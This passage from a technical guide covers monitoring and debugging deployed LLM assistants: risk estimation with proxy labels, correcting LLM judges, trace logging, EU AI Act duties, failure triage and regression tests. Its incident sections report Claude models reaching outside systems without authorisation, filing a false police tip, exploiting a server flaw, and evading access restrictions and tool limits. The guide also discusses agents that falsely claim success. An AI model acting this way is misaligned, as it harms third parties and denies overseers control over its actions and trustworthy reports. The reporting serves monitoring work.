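The first term needs no labels, so the shop can estimate it from N unlabelled cases. It estimates the second, the proxy's average mistake, from n labelled ones:

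R̂ = (1/N) Σ Fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Eᵢ − Fᵢ).

If both groups are random samples of current traffic, the estimate is right on average however bad the proxy is. Its variance is Var(F)/N + Var(E − F)/n. With plenty of unlabelled cases the first part is tiny, so the proxy helps if its mistakes vary less than the errors themselves. A weight η on F protects against a poor proxy:

R̂ = (η/N) Σ Fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Eᵢ − ηFᵢ).

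With η = 0 this is the ordinary average of the labels. The best weight is Cov(E, F) / ((1 + n/N) Var(F)), which is close to zero for an uninformative proxy.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. They compute η from earlier data only, so the guarantee against false alarms still holds. At each time step, their monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In the first experiment, photographs became steadily noisier, and a larger network supplied the proxy labels. In the second, a small language model received harder questions from step 200, and another language model supplied the proxy answers.

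| | Average error rate passes the limit | Alarm with labels and proxy | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | step 600 | step 760 | step 800 |
| Harder questions | step 280 | step 500 | step 530 |

The proxy shortened the delay by 20% in the first case and 12% in the second. A monitor without labels raised no alarm on the photographs during the experiment. Better proxies helped more; on the questions, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the proxy and at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model. When the proxy was inaccurate, the method with the adaptive weight was about as fast as using labels alone, but with a fixed weight it could be slower.

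These experiments allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a service where alarms call out staff. In a separate test on questions without a harmful shift, Zhang and colleagues set a target of 15%, and the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below that target throughout.

### Correcting an LLM judge

The same formula corrects a failure rate measured by an LLM judge, whose biases would otherwise go straight into the result. Suppose the shop's judge flags 90% of failures and 2% of acceptable conversations. Since acceptable conversations are so common, it flags

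0.9 × 1.28% + 0.02 × 98.72% = 3.13%

of all conversations, well over twice the true failure rate. Now suppose that staff find eight failures in their 500 conversations, and the judge flags 18 of the same 500. The labels alone give 1.6%. The corrected estimate is 3.13% + (8 − 18)/500 = 1.13%. It is lower because the judge flagged 3.6% of the sample but only 3.13% of all traffic, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many failures.

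Giving the judge full weight, however, makes the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. The standard error rises from 0.50 to 0.64 percentage points because the judge's false flags outnumber the real failures. With the best weight, about 0.36, the standard error falls to 0.41 points. Matching that without a judge would take 735 random labels, so the judge helps but doesn't save many hours of reading.

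*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting the judge's rate as one would a classifier's under label shift. For the shop, this gives (3.13% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1.28%, provided the judge still flags the same shares of failures and of acceptable conversations. A prediction-powered correction based on labels from before the launch would subtract 1.94 points and give 1.19%. But when failures are rare, the label-shift correction is very sensitive to the estimated share of acceptable conversations that the judge flags. An estimate of 3% instead of 2%, an error that could easily occur with 500 labels, would lower the result to 0.15%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also warns that corrections from small calibration sets can be unstable. Neither correction is reliable with old labels if the judge makes different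 mistakes on the new line, so the labels should come from current traffic.

In simulations from *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), the statistical guarantee held even when all the LLM judges failed together on about 8% of cases. The guarantee depends on people checking a random sample of cases, and a poor judge only increases the number of checks needed.

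A team that treats its judge as the truth can also mistake a new version of the judge for a change in the product. To tell the two apart, Li has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Changes in the product cannot affect these scores, so a second test martingale on the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels detects only changes in the judge. If this second alarm comes before the main one or within a set time after it, the monitor attributes the change to the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the monitor identified the cause in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

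### Choosing which conversations to label

The shop could spend half its labels on conversations that the OOD detector flags. After the launch, 1,680 conversations a day are flagged, with 242.4 failures, and 48,320 are not, with 397.6 failures. If staff label 250 from each group, they find about 36 failures in the first and two in the second. The raw rate, 38 out of 500, is 7.6%, far above the true rate, because flagged conversations are heavily overrepresented. The shop has to weight each group by its share of traffic:

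0.0336 × 14.43% + 0.9664 × 0.82% = 1.28%.

| Daily labels | Failures found | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random | 6.4 | 0.50 points |
| 60 flagged, 440 unflagged | 12.3 | 0.44 points |
| 250 flagged, 250 unflagged | 38.1 | 0.56 points |

The equal split finds six times as many failures to study but measures the overall rate less precisely. Each unflagged label represents 193 conversations, so one more or one fewer failure among those labels changes the estimate by 0.39 points. The most precise split puts only 60 labels on flagged conversations.

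More generally, an operator can set a separate probability π of labelling each case and weight each labelled case by 1/π. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) concentrated labels on cases where a model was uncertain and, in its best case, needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods. But *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives an example in which targeted labelling did worse than random labelling because some cases had extreme sampling probabilities.

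A better detector would make the equal split more attractive. Advani trained a small classifier on records of agent runs to find false claims of success. The classifier flagged 10% of runs and caught 72% of these failures, and half of its flags were correct. The best LLM judge caught 13%. If a detector caught 72% of the shop's failures at the same flag rate, only 9% of its flags would be correct, because failures are rarer there. The equal split would still find 24 failures a day and reduce the standard error to 0.40 points.

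The equal split is also much better for a separate alarm on the flagged group. Before the launch, 250 flagged conversations contain 1.25 failures on average, and the chance of six or more is about 0.2%. After the launch they contain 36 on average, so an alarm triggered by six failures is practically certain to go off on the first day. This alarm shows that the flagged group has got worse, but not that the overall rate has passed its limit. Finding failures that the detector misses, such as those from a shorter return window, still requires labels from unflagged conversations.

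Even with 500 random labels, the shop can do better by counting failures separately for each product line. About 20 of the labels concern the new line. An alarm set to go off at two failures among these labels has a 91% chance of going off on the first day, but only a 1% chance if the line's failure rate is 0.75%. Li found a similar advantage in an experiment where quality fell in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the mild version of the decline, but separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same labelling budgets.

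Another plan is to save labels while inputs look familiar and label heavily when they change. Cao tested this on census data with a model trained in California. With 0.2% of cases labelled in normal operation, the best rule that ignored the inputs took about 12 times as long as this plan to detect harmful shifts in an income prediction task. But the plan could miss a rise in errors entirely if the inputs didn't change, so Cao also tested a hybrid that always labels some cases.

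Such a plan uses many labels on harmless shifts. The inputs from Washington, DC, differed from California's about as much as South Dakota's did, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. The input-triggered rule requested over 99% of the labels in DC, even though the model had become more accurate there. A typical alarm needs 1,925 conversations, which the refund assistant receives in less than an hour, but staff would need 96 hours to read them.

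## Recording live failures and finding their causes

An alarm shows that failures have become more common, but not what went wrong in any of them. To find the causes, engineers need a trace of each run, which is the full record of its inputs, model calls, tool calls and outputs, along with the versions of everything that produced them. They can then triage the failures, which means sorting them by cause, frequency and severity to decide what to repair first.

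### What a trace must hold

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) divides each step of a programming agent's run into four parts: the agent's logged reasoning, its statement of what it is doing, its tool call, and the tool's output. These parts are the core of a trace, but some failures come from the settings and software around the model, so the refund assistant's traces should include information about these too.

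| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The customer's messages and the order record, as the assistant received them | Whether a delivery date was missing or the assistant misread it |
| Retrieved policy text, with its version | Whether the assistant had the right return window |
| Every tool call, with its arguments and full result | Whether the assistant paid the refund it announced |
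| Versions of the model, prompt and code | Whether the failures began with a change by the operator |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Whether the model had less time to think, or chance played a larger part in its choice of words |
| Detector scores and thresholds | Why no detector stopped the conversation |
| Permissions and network access | What the assistant was really able to do |
| The time of each step | Whether the failure followed a long pause |

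Operators should log each request as sent to the model, because the program around the model may have altered it. In the Claude Code bug of March 26, that program kept sending the server an instruction to discard all but the latest block of reasoning. A log of the conversation as the user saw it would have looked complete.

A failure record also needs to include the system's actual permissions, because its instructions may describe them wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

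Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Even with identical settings, a hosted model may give different replies to the same prompt, so the trace must include the reply itself.

At 100 kilobytes per trace, the shop's 50,000 daily conversations take up 5 gigabytes, so it can keep them all. A larger service may have to keep only a sample. It should wait until each conversation ends, then keep every trace with a tool error or detector flag, plus a random share of the rest. It also has to record its probability of keeping each trace, which it needs to work out true failure rates later. Complaints can arrive weeks after a conversation, so it makes sense to keep every trace for a month or so before discarding any.

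Traces also contain personal data. A program can replace each name, address and card number before storage with a code that stays the same when the customer returns. It should shift dates rather than delete them, because without dates nobody could tell whether the assistant had misread a delivery date or misapplied the return window. Shifting all the dates in a trace by the same number of days preserves the intervals, although it can hide a link to a policy change on a particular day. Automatic removal will miss some details in free text and photographs, so the shop should also restrict who can read the traces and delete them after a fixed period. These changes to the data will make some failures harder to reproduce, such as an error caused by an unusual address format.

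### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems used for hiring, for credit scoring and as safety components of regulated products. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise.

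The provider must also report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Until the provider has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, which a rushed repair to the model could easily do.

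The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so a provider has to confirm which date applies to its system. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The refund assistant is probably not high-risk, since refunds are not on the Act's list, but EU data-protection law would still cover the traces of customers in the EU.

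### Confirming failures and removing duplicates

The first step in triage is to check that each suspected failure is real. Wang and colleagues began with 500 failed runs of programming agents. They removed 88 because the task was ambiguous and 48 because the tests checked requirements that were not in the task. So it was unclear in 27% of the cases whether the agent was to blame. At the shop, staff should judge each outcome by the policy in force on the day of the conversation, which is one reason to store the policy's version.

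Next, staff merge duplicates. A customer who tries four times to return the same jacket may produce four failed conversations, and a ten-minute outage of the payment system may produce hundreds. Engineers need to investigate each problem only once, but they should keep a count of the conversations and customers it affected to rank the failures later.

### Grouping failures by cause

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, manually sorted failures on 150 programming tasks into nine categories and 25 subcategories. They compared three tools, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved between 49% and 53% of the tasks in the full benchmark. Despite similar scores, the tools failed in different ways. One followed a fixed sequence of stages and often looked for the fault in the wrong part of the code. The other two, both agents, more often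 got stuck in repetitive loops while trying to repair the fault. The success rates alone would have given no reason to repair the tools differently.

Reading failures is slow, so engineers may want software to propose the groups. A program can convert each failure into a vector and look for clusters. Vectors based only on the customer's request tend to group failures by topic, so a misread date and an unpaid refund could end up in the same cluster because both customers were returning shoes. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) computes each vector from both the question and a language model's description of how the wrong answer differs from the correct one. A clustering algorithm then finds the dense groups and leaves the remaining failures unassigned.

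A language model also writes a description of each cluster. To keep it from making the description too broad, ProbeLLM shows it a few failures from the centre of the cluster and several from the edge, pairing each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. For example, suppose the assistant wrongly refunds headphones bought 20 days ago but correctly refunds a pair bought 10 days ago. The contrast suggests that the problem is the return window, not headphones in general.

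ProbeLLM searches for failures by generating questions with checkable answers, rather than collecting failures from live use. Some questions cover new topics and others are variations on earlier questions. The search favours branches that have produced many failures or that it has rarely tried. On Llama 3.1 8B, 37% of the failures it found fitted no cluster, compared with 61% and 77% for two earlier methods. On four other models the share ranged from 32% to 51%, so people would still have to sort many failures by hand.

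The comparison is probably biased in favor of ProbeLLM, because variations on one question tend to form dense clusters. Cluster size also depends on which areas the search covered, so it doesn't show how often customers would meet the problem. The shop could still apply the clustering step to its own confirmed failures, provided staff have also confirmed some similar conversations that went well.

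Suppose the new product line has a 14-day return window, but the policy text the assistant retrieves mentions only the general 30-day window. The assistant then pays refunds to customers who return products too late. Triage might divide the 640 daily failures as follows.

| Cause | New line | Older products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the wrong return window and pays | 280 | 0 | 280 |
| Misreads the order record and refuses a valid claim | 80 | 120 | 200 |
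| Announces a refund but never pays it | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Other | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 240 | 640 |

The new line would then involve both concept shift, in the return window, and covariate shift, in the unfamiliar order records. Staff could see this without reading all 640 failures, because about 44 of a random hundred, give or take ten, would concern the return window. Finding a hundred failures is harder than reading them. One in five conversations on the new line is a failure, but on the older products staff would have to read 200 random conversations to find one.

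### Comparing failures with traffic

A group with many failures may simply have many customers. To allow for this, engineers divide its share of failures by its share of traffic, a ratio they call lift:

lift = share of failures / share of traffic.

The new line produces 400 of the 640 failures, or 62.5%, from 4% of the traffic, so its lift (share of failures divided by share of traffic) is 15.6. The older products have a lift of 37.5% / 96% = 0.39. Lift also equals the group's failure rate divided by the overall rate, which for the new line is 20% / 1.28%.

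Small groups can have a high lift by chance. If a product has 20 conversations a day and a true failure rate of 0.5%, it has a 10% chance of at least one failure on a given day. A single failure would give it a lift of about 4. With 200 such products, around 19 would have a lift at least that high every day, so the shop should wait until a group has enough conversations or stands out on several days.

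The result also depends on how the shop found the failures. Its OOD detector flags 240 failures on the new line and only 2.4 on the older products, so counting only flagged failures would put the new line's share at 99% instead of 62.5%. Counting only complaints can understate that share. Suppose customers never complain about a refund they should not have received, but complain about one in three of the other failures. The shop then gets 40 complaints about the new line and 80 about older products, so the new line's share appears to be 33%, and the most common cause of failure produces no complaints.

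Ratings can be more misleading than complaints because customers may rate a failure highly. A customer has good reason to give the assistant five stars after it wrongly refunds a late return, or after it falsely says a refund is on its way and the customer hasn't yet checked their bank account. Complaints are still useful for finding examples, but the shop needs its random sample to estimate how common each cause is.

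### Finding the first wrong step

A failed run often goes wrong before its last step. When the assistant pays a refund after the return window has closed, the payment follows logically from the wrong policy text it retrieved earlier. Adding a warning to the payment step would leave that text in place.

Wang and colleagues use a definition from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues on attributing an agent's failures. A step in a failed run is decisive if some replacement for it, with all earlier steps unchanged, leads to a successful run. The goal is to find the earliest decisive step. In the refund example, an engineer could substitute the correct policy text and let the assistant continue. If it now refuses the refund, the retrieval step was decisive. Since a model's replies vary, the engineer should repeat this test several times.

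Taken literally, the definition would often select the first step, because a good enough replacement there could solve the whole task. Wang and colleagues' annotation guide avoids this by counting a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a wrong direction, not while it is still considering several. Two annotators using the guide agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In a check on 30 runs, the annotators corrected the step they had marked and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded. Correcting that step was therefore enough, though other repairs might also have worked.

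The resulting benchmark, RootSE, has 102 failed runs averaging 52 steps each. Tool output makes up about 75% of their text. TrajAudit, the automated method, first hides any output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error" or "exception". A language model then reads the failed test and guesses which phase of the work went wrong. Finally, an agent looks for the decisive step and can reopen hidden output.

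The table compares TrajAudit with earlier methods. None of the methods has access to a correct solution. Three of the earlier methods give a language model the trace, either all at once, one step at a time, or in successive halves. TRAIL uses a list of 20 error types to find all the errors, and a model then picks the earliest decisive one. FAMAS compares several runs of the same task and looks for behaviour associated with failure.

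| Method | Exact step | Within three steps | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 24.5% | 52.0% | 42.4% |
| One step at a time | 22.6% | 44.1% | 14.7% |
| Successive halves | 11.8% | 39.2% | – |
| TRAIL | 30.4% | 50.0% | 40.6% |
| FAMAS | 30.4% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| TrajAudit | 52.0% | 65.7% | 52.9% |

Choosing one of 52 steps at random would be right about 2% of the time, so all of these methods do better than chance. Searching by halves is fragile because it takes about six correct decisions in a row. A method that got each decision right 70% of the time would find the step in 12% of runs. TrajAudit's accuracy fell to 38.2% without hiding output and to 34.3% without the first guess. With other language models in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy ranged from 40.2% to 55.9%.

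Even the best method is wrong nearly half the time, and the runs it was tested on were probably easier than average. Wang and colleagues kept only runs that failed exactly one test, because several failed tests can have several causes. The method would also need changes to work on refund conversations. A live conversation has no failed test to show what went wrong, so staff would have to write down the correct outcome. When a service reports success without doing anything, its reply contains no word like "error", so TrajAudit would hide this key output until the agent reopened it.

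At 138,000 tokens per run, diagnosing all 640 failures would take 88 million tokens a day. Diagnosing a few from each group and having a person check the results would use fewer tokens.

However, that person may be misled. In Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues' *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), six staff members at Westermo, a maker of network equipment, judged an agent's reports on two real test failures. They valued the evidence section most because it pointed them to relevant log entries before they had accepted or rejected the proposed cause. But they warned that a plausible wrong cause could keep influencing an investigation after they had put the report aside. If the agent called something normal, one of them said, "you might not even think about looking there". They also found the agent's uncalibrated confidence values hard to interpret.

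The trial also compared a single agent with a team of specialised agents. Staff preferred the single agent's report on one of the two failures and the team's on the other. The single agent took about 40 seconds and cost about 0.75 Swedish kronor per report, while the team took about 130 seconds and cost 1.5 to 1.75 kronor. Two failures are too few to show which design is more accurate, but the single agent seems a reasonable place to start because it is cheaper.

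### Ranking by frequency and severity

The shop can rank the groups by multiplying each one's frequency by its average cost. Suppose a wrong payment costs $40 and a wrong refusal $25, while a false announcement costs $90 because it leads to further calls and disputed payments. The wrong return window then costs $11,200 a day, the false announcements $9,000 and the misread records $5,000. The false announcements should therefore rank above the misread records, even though they are half as common.

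Averages work poorly for rare, severe failures. If the assistant showed a customer somebody else's address once, that case would rank last by frequency, and the shop could only guess how much harm it did. The shop should investigate every such case separately, even if there is only one.

### The Claude Code investigation

The causes of a failure can be hard to separate. Claude Code's answers got worse in March and April 2026 because of three changes, which affected different models and which Anthropic ended at different times.

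| Change | In force | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that kept the default |
| Bug that cleared old reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that had been idle for over an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new prompt |

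Only the first two overlapped, and for several days in mid-April none of the three was in effect. To users it still looked like one long, erratic decline. One person might have been affected by both the lower effort and the bug on the same day, while a colleague who had raised the effort setting and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing.

Comparing failure rates by effort setting, idle time and prompt version would have been more informative than grouping the complaints by symptom, which would not have separated the causes, so a trace needs to include those fields. The bug dropped the agent's reasoning for its earlier choices, so the agent repeated itself and picked odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also explains a seemingly unrelated complaint, that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Each time the program dropped old reasoning, the server could no longer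 reuse its stored copy of the conversation and had to process more text afresh.

Anthropic's tests missed the three changes for different reasons. In one case, they showed that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster, and the company judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, so the company reversed the change.

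The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after an hour's pause, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes with access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

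The length limit told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. After it had passed the tests before release, engineers investigating the complaints removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, a method called ablation:

effect of a line = score with the full prompt − score without that line.

One evaluation in a broader set showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic immediately withdrew the limit.

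A three-point loss is easy to miss. If a model passes 70% of 200 tasks, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Each run must include about 1,900 tasks for the loss to be twice the standard error, though comparing the two prompts task by task can reduce that number. Testing many lines also produces false leads. If 40 harmless lines are each tested at the 5% significance level, about two will appear to matter.

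Removing one line at a time can also miss a cause. If two lines each ask for short answers, removing either may change nothing because the other still applies, so engineers should also remove related lines together. Anthropic found that the length limit had caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, and the ablation could detect this because those other changes stayed in place.

Anthropic says that users made the diagnosis possible by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples. In early March, their reports had been hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. The company has since promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public and to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt.

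### Failures that nobody looks for

A complete trace is of little use until someone reads or searches it. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

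Anthropic and the police both had a record of the failure before either noticed it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not find the tip in its test logs until September 28, ten weeks later. Anthropic told the police on October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam.

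The trace also points to a cause. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which banned purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but did not ban the use of forms in general. A search for forbidden actions such as purchases would have missed this run.

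Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups the tip with other unintended actions on real websites. In some cases Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic describes most of these as persistence, where the model cannot complete a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping. It rates the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal, but has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

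A company can also miss failures if its search leaves out some of the relevant logs. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three cases. It had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set. Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

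Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan selected 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The shop can use the same two stages to check announced refunds against its payment records. Every night, a program could pick out the announcements without a matching payment, and a language model could then read those conversations to rule out refunds that staff had paid by hand or that were still in progress. This would find the hundred false announcements made each day, but not the 280 refunds outside the return window, which need the separate check against the policy.

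## Turning failures into test cases

A repair may fix only some of the affected conversations or break others. Once triage has found the cause of a failure, engineers therefore turn the failure into regression tests before they start on the repair. A regression test is a stored case with a pass condition, and engineers rerun it after every change. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends rerunning the tests after any change to the prompt, the knowledge base, the tools or the model.

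The refund assistant's most common failure is a good candidate for a test case. It pays late refunds on the new line because it applies the general 30-day return window instead of the 14-day one.

### Reducing the failure to its smallest case

A real conversation contains a lot that has nothing to do with the failure, such as a complaint about the courier. Without it, the test is cheaper to run and shows more clearly what the failure depends on. Delta debugging, an established method for ordinary software, does the cutting automatically. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, adapted it to language models that refuse harmless requests. A program takes these steps:

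1. It splits the input into two blocks.
2. It removes one block at a time and runs the model on the rest.
3. If the failure persists, it keeps the shorter input and continues with one block fewer, but never fewer than two.
4. If every removal makes the failure disappear, it doubles the number of blocks, up to one per sentence or word.
5. It stops when the blocks cannot get any smaller and the failure needs all of them.

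Suppose a customer's message has eight sentences, and the assistant pays the late refund only if its input includes both the third, which names the product, and the sixth, which asks for the money back. The program finds this pair in 14 runs, although there are 255 possible selections of sentences. Engineers can then shorten the order record and the policy text in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues cut whole sentences first and single words only at the end, so that most of the shortened prompts still made sense. In one example, a model refused to explain how to kill a background process. The program reduced the question to the word "kill", and the model answered when "kill" was replaced with "terminate".

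They ran the models at temperature zero to limit random variation. With a live assistant, engineers should run each shortened case several times. If a failure occurs in 70% of runs, a single run misses it 30% of the time, but three runs all miss it only about 3% of the time.

The smallest failing case may not show why the original failed. Zhou and colleagues point out that one prompt can contain several minimal triggers, and that a fragment may fail for a different reason from the full prompt. Shortening a prompt can also change the correct answer. One of their prompts asked for a misleading email for a security training exercise, and the program reduced it to "create misleading", which no longer mentions the harmless purpose. At the shop, the program might delete a sentence explaining that the product arrived broken, a fact that could entitle the customer to a refund after 14 days. Someone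 therefore has to work out the correct outcome again for the shortened case.

### Writing the pass condition

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests writing tests so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. It recommends exact checks by a program where possible and LLM judges where necessary, with people checking the judges. An exact check works when the correct outcome leaves a definite record, such as a payment, while a judge is useful when many wordings would be acceptable.

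| Failure | Exact check | What may need a judge |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refunds a product too late | The payment system shows no refund | Whether the reply explains the 14-day limit and promises no exception |
| The assistant refuses a valid claim | The payment system shows one refund of the right amount | Usually nothing |
| The assistant announces a refund but never pays it | The payment system shows a refund if the reply announced one | Whether the reply announced one |

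The exact check in the first row is not enough, because an assistant that crashed before replying would also pass. To prevent this, ProbeAgent, a system for testing agents, runs every new test twice before using it, once with a reference solution that must pass and once with an agent that does nothing and must fail. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *ProbeAgent* that many faulty tests still got through. Over 1,451 rounds of building tests with a language model, the two runs eliminated 349 candidates. The same model, reading the instructions and the checking code in a separate session, rejected another 638. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the work.

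Exact checks can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, partly because the checker rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic corrected such faults and gave the agent a less restrictive harness. Anthropic also advises against checking every step, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author did not foresee. But in the PrefixGuard study, some retail agents that passed a database check had broken the refund rule. The shop should therefore check the steps its policy requires, such as retrieving the order before paying, and let the agent choose the rest.

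An engineer can use a language model to write the checks, but the model should not do work that ordinary code can do exactly. NL2Test, an industrial tool that turns recorded traces into tests, at first produced many checks on fields that did not exist or that changed with every run. According to *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (2026), NL2Test's developers then limited the model to questions of meaning, such as what result a step should have, and used code to remove unstable fields and validate the output. They also found that more checks did not necessarily improve a test.

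Anyone who uses a judge needs to know how often it is right, and simple agreement with people can be misleading. If 95 of 100 sample replies are acceptable, a judge that passes everything agrees with staff 95% of the time but finds no failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For this judge, both kinds of agreement are 95%, so κ is 0. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers that people had compared. The judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the pairs, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were very consistent when they repeated a comparison, yet they chose the answer in one position about 63% and 69% of the time, respectively. An unbiased judge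 would have chosen it half the time. Rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on this one and twentieth on another, so the shop has to test a judge on its own conversations.

### Variants that test the explanation

A repair may work only on the stored case, so engineers add variants that keep the suspected cause and change everything else. These variants also test whether the suspected cause is the real one. ProbeAgent builds them automatically. A language model first identifies the error in a failed run, where it occurred, what triggered it and what action would have avoided it. ProbeAgent then creates sibling tasks, which keep the trigger but change the subject, data, tools, names or output format. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet and never saved its report, a sibling task might require it to query a database and save the result in another format.

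The same agent attempts each sibling, and an LLM judge decides whether the same error has recurred. Other errors don't count. With at least three siblings, ProbeAgent attributes the error to the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in two-thirds or more of them, and to the original task if it recurs in none.

Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations this way.

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
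| The error recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| The error recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| The error recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings were available | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half described an error that did not recur in any sibling. But with only three siblings, an error that recurs in 30% of similar tasks has a 34% chance of appearing in none of them. The same language model also built the tasks, wrote the explanations and judged recurrence, so the three steps could share a mistake. Even so, the results are a good reason not to base a repair on one convincing explanation of one trace.

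For the late refunds, the shop could test the assistant on requests for other products from the new line, requests made 16 or 25 days after purchase, and messages that are in Spanish or give only an order number. If the assistant grants nearly all of these refunds, the missing policy text remains a good explanation. If it grants them only when customers are angry, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

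### Cases that should stay the same

An assistant that refuses every refund would do well on a suite that contains only late refund requests. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested web search in its Claude app. Its engineers needed some questions that the model should look up, such as the weather, and others that it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

Repairs often break things that worked before. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten coding models each worked through chains of up to 20 requests to change a program. According to labels from language models, damage to existing behaviour was the most common cause of a chain's first failure for every model, at 37% to 55%. In 1,111 of 1,251 such cases, the agent had broken something it had added for an earlier request, and it had never seen the tests that caught the damage.

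The shop's tests for the late refunds might include these cases:

| Product and time since purchase | Correct outcome | Purpose | Shown to the person writing the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New headphones, 20 days | Refuse | Reproduces the failure | Yes |
| New headphones, 16 days, in Spanish | Refuse | Same cause in another language | Yes |
| New speaker, 25 days, order number only | Refuse | Same cause with another product | No |
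| New headphones, 10 days | Pay | Within the new window | Yes |
| Older line of shoes, 20 days | Pay | Within the general window | No |
| Older line of shoes, 40 days | Refuse | Outside both windows | Yes |

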